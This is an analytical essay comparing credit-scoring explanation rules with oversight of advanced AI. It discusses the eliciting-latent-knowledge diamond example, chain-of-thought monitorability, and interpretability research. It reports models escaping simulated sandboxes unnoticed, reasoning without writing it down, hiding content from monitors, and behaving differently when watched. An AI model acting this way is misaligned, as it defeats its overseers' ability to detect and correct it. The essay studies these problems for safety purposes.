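The AI Act could have more influence because compliance costs money. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission placed some long-established uses of logistic regression outside the act's definition of an AI system. Lenders can therefore argue that a traditional scorecard is exempt, though the wording is unclear and a regulator might disagree. If the argument succeeds, a bank that replaces its scorecard with boosted trees will have to pay for documentation, testing and oversight that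 the act would not otherwise require. A large lender could easily recover that cost through fewer defaults, but for a small one it could be a reason to keep the scorecard.

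## How far does the credit precedent carry to advanced AI?

The credit precedent lends some support to modest rules for advanced AI, such as a duty to keep a system's written reasoning readable, but much less to a rule that people must understand the whole system. Lenders lost little accuracy by keeping scorecards, people had chosen and named every input, and a bad model eventually led to defaults that anyone could count. None of this reliably holds for the most capable AI systems, which carry out long tasks on their own and can produce results that their overseers cannot judge.

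### What a model knows and what it reports

A refusal notice only has to list the inputs that counted against an applicant. Overseers of advanced AI may need to learn facts that a system has worked out but that do not appear in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

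Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and the problem is to extract that information.

An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal calculations. The developers train it on simple cases where people know whether the diamond is safe, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

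- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's calculations into human concepts and answers from those.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose people label all 10,000 questions in the training set correctly. Both reporters then get a perfect score, so the data doesn't favour the truthful one. If people mislabel 20 questions, the human simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the direct translator scores 9,980. Training would then favour a reporter that reports that the diamond is safe whenever a theft is good enough to fool a person.

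Translation is also harder when the system's concepts differ from ours. A person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor might represent what is at each point in space. That conversion is easy, but concepts that people lack may have no easy conversion. Christiano and colleagues consider this mismatch a crucial part of the problem. Boosted trees in lending mostly avoid it because their inputs are familiar, such as missed payments and card balances, and only the combinations are hard to follow.

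A lender could still create its own human simulator. If it trained a language model to write refusal notices and rewarded the ones that examiners found convincing, the model would learn to write convincing notices, whether or not they gave the real reasons for the refusal.

### Allowing only readable world models

One way around the problem is to allow only systems whose model of the world people can read. Overseers could then look up what the system predicts about the diamond itself instead of relying on the footage.

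In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI that could work this way. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For the vault, the world model might have separate variables for the diamond's location and the camera image. The specification would refer to the location, so a plan that preserved only the image would fail.

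The program that searches for plans could remain opaque, because the verifier checks the plans it produces. Some US lenders divide the work similarly, using machine learning to find variables for an ordinary regression.

The weak point is the world model. If it leaves out a tunnel under the vault, the verifier can approve a plan that loses the diamond. Engineers could probably write a good enough model of a vault or a power station. A system that negotiates contracts or runs a research project would need a model of people and institutions, and nobody has written a readable one that covers nearly as much as large language models learn from text.

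The standard objection to such a restriction is that unrestricted systems would outcompete restricted ones. Christiano and colleagues consider avoiding systems that choose plans people can't follow, but they worry that such systems may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to deploy them despite the risks. Gayler made much the same argument about lenders in 2006, but lenders faced little pressure as long as the gain from complex models was small or short-lived. The strength of the objection for AI depends on how much worse a readable system would perform.

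### Is frontier AI becoming harder to read?

Nobody has built a fully readable system that can do what frontier models do, so researchers are now trying to understand opaque ones. Overseers can read the text a model writes while working on a problem, or study the model's internal calculations. The evidence on written reasoning has become discouraging, while that on internal calculations is more hopeful but disputed.

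Many language models reason in ordinary language, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw this as a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can search the text for signs of intended misbehaviour. They also thought the opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning when instructed to, which suggested that they might also struggle to hide things from a monitor.

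By December the picture was worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, gives the main figures:

- **Reasoning without writing.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could manage only problems of about 6 minutes.
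- **Controlling what it writes.** Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Escaping unnoticed.** Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can do. In the weakest one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

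The escape figure is less alarming than it sounds. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, so the test provides little direct evidence about written reasoning. It does show that watching actions is a poor substitute for reading that reasoning.

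OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that ordinary progress is part of the cause. Wang and colleagues studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Unwritten reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

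Here N is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th actual word. A model that assigns every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes a model more capable, but they also unintentionally make its reasoning harder to monitor.

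A model's design can have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its working state through the same layers several times. Such a network can do more calculation before it writes each word, so less of its reasoning has to appear as text.

Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, and a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning might still have to write things down during a week-long task. Unwritten reasoning matters most if it becomes sufficient for tasks where a failure would be dangerous. The increase from 6 minutes to 40 suggests that it is improving quickly, though two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

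Developers may be able to train some of the lost readability back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H stands for uncertainty. Suppose a monitor rates an output as equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning would make it 90% sure, 0.47 bits would remain, so the reasoning would have supplied 0.53 bits. The team tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because its developers had trained it against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This is encouraging, but reasoning can help predict what a model will do and still leave out why.

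### Reading the calculations inside

A neural network's basic units are neurons, each of which responds to certain patterns. For years, researchers believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, which would make them useless for understanding what a network was doing. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

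In a preliminary check of one open language model, Cammarata and others at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. They did not yet understand 2% to 4% of neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools account for part of the difference. Cammarata warns that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job.

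*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Most of the methods the team tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An outcomes test alone would have missed that, so here overseers learned something they needed to know by looking inside the model.

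The sceptics mostly doubt that understanding neurons amounts to understanding a model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the diamond example, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described its shift towards solving particular safety problems.

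Size is also a difficulty, because larger models can use many more neurons for each word. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. When the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a layer, one model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed if the same rise in error was allowed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

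Boosted trees have the same problem, because each tree is readable but their sum is not. Even if every neuron in a large language model had one clear job, an overseer would still have to work out what hundreds of thousands of them do together. Cammarata's findings make the concept mismatch look less severe in today's models. But Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, and evidence about current models can't rule out that case for later ones.

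### How lending differs

| Condition | US consumer lending | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Performance lost | AUC about 0.015 to 0.03 lower with a scorecard or regression | Very large for a fully readable system; unknown for readable reasoning |
| Competitors bound | Nearly all lenders by the notice duty; only banks by the model risk guidance | No rule binds developers in every country |
| Source of the concepts | People define the inputs | Training produces them |
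| Checking outcomes | Defaults appear within a year or two | Some results are easy to check, but a hidden failure can look like success |
| Who gets the explanation | Each refused applicant | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Cost of a failure | A bad loan or a wrongful refusal | Possibly harm to many people who never used the system |

The most important difference is how much performance a readability requirement would sacrifice. A scorecard does the same job as a boosted-tree model, only slightly worse. A fully readable AI system could not currently do most of what people want from a frontier model, so a rule requiring one would eliminate the product. Requiring only readable reasoning should sacrifice much less performance, but the loss may grow. A lender that keeps its scorecard forgoes roughly the same small gain each year. If better pretraining keeps moving reasoning out of the text,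 an AI developer would have to forgo more with each new model, or find a training method that brings the reasoning back into the text.

Lending is also mostly local. A foreign bank that lends in the United States has to give reasons for denying credit, as domestic lenders do, and Americans can't easily get a car loan from a lender abroad. AI models cross borders much more easily, and users anywhere can download some of them. Europe can demand reports from developers that sell there, but a developer could gain a great deal from an unreadable model without selling it, by using it for AI research. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that AI systems are accelerating that research. Developers outside a rule's reach would be in the position of US nonbank lenders, which adopted machine learning more widely than banks did.

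*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). In the same article, safety researchers observed that OpenAI's own model, Astra, appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Developers can evidently see the danger and still fail to avoid it on their own.

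Lenders can check their models against events. A model that underestimates risk leads to too many defaults, and the bank finds out within a year or two even if nobody there understands the model. Some AI work is just as easy to check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. But an AI's plan that tampers with a camera passes every check that relies on that camera. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网. A credit model gives an applicant the same score whether or not anyone is monitoring it. The German banks that understated their risks did respond to scrutiny, but that was because people were using the models to game the rules.

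The notice duty also gave millions of people a personal interest in it, because every refused applicant gets a letter. Consumer groups defend the letters, and only Congress can abolish them. People get no such letter about how an AI system planned its work. Constantin writes that in Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers everywhere give outsiders access to their models' reasoning and publish four indicators. Two concern the quality of the reasoning, including whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, and two concern how well monitoring works. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed the full set. Such rules resemble the bank guidance, which the US agencies loosened,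 more than the notice duty, because they inform experts and have no natural group of defenders.

The cost of a failure makes a rule for AI more valuable but no easier to follow. Suppose a readable system would cost its developer $10 billion a year in lost revenue but lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The rule would be worth having, because it would reduce society's expected losses by $20 billion a year. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that in a disaster, so its own expected losses would fall by only $1 billion a year, and it would be $9 billion a year better off without the rule. A lender needs a rule less to make it careful about defaults, because it bears most of the loss from a bad loan itself.

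### The case for taking encouragement

The notice duty has been in force for fifty years and has outlasted the paper scorecard. It now applies to boosted trees and neural networks without amendment because Congress specified what applicants must learn rather than which models lenders may use. It bound nearly all competing lenders from the start. It also gave them a reason to pay for methods of explaining and constraining complex models. Some of these methods, such as monotonicity constraints, reduce accuracy only slightly on large data sets.

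An early rule for AI might work in the same way. If developers knew they would have to keep reasoning readable, they would have a reason to look for training methods like Bakker and Anwar's before committing to designs that make it unreadable. There are also far fewer frontier developers to regulate than lenders, and some of their leaders are asking for common rules, whereas US banks complained about the model risk guidance.

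### The case that it misleads

The rule that lasted in lending required very little, since a lender can comply even if no one there understands its model. The 1997 bulletin, the 2011 guidance and the CFPB's circular on complex models came closer to requiring understanding, but agencies withdrew or replaced all three in 2025 and 2026. The new bank guidance does not cover generative AI. The history of credit regulation offers no example of a requirement that models be understandable surviving where it heavily burdened competitors.

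A duty to explain could also appear to work in AI while failing. A developer could meet it with a human simulator, which would give clear answers that matched what people already believed. Those answers would be wrong mainly in the cases the rule existed to catch. In lending, an examiner who has the model can recompute the reasons and compare them with the notice. That kind of check depends on a truthful description of the model, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee one for a system whose concepts people may not share. A notice duty for AI could therefore last fifty years and do little to reduce the danger.

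Writers on advanced AI seldom draw on credit scoring. Rudin comes closest to a principle that would cover both. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Such a model arguably exists for credit files, but none exists for a frontier AI system, so her rule would permit the black box there. Extending her argument to systems that learn their own concepts from raw text would also require assuming that the problem Christiano and colleagues raised does not exist.

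The argument that the credit precedent misleads is stronger than the argument for following it when a plan would allow only readable world models, at least for general-purpose systems. It has less force against a duty to keep written reasoning readable. Developers would still be free to use complex models under such a duty, and outsiders could test the reasoning by planting misbehaviour and counting how often a monitor caught it. The testers would know the right answer in each case, but their results would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to plant.
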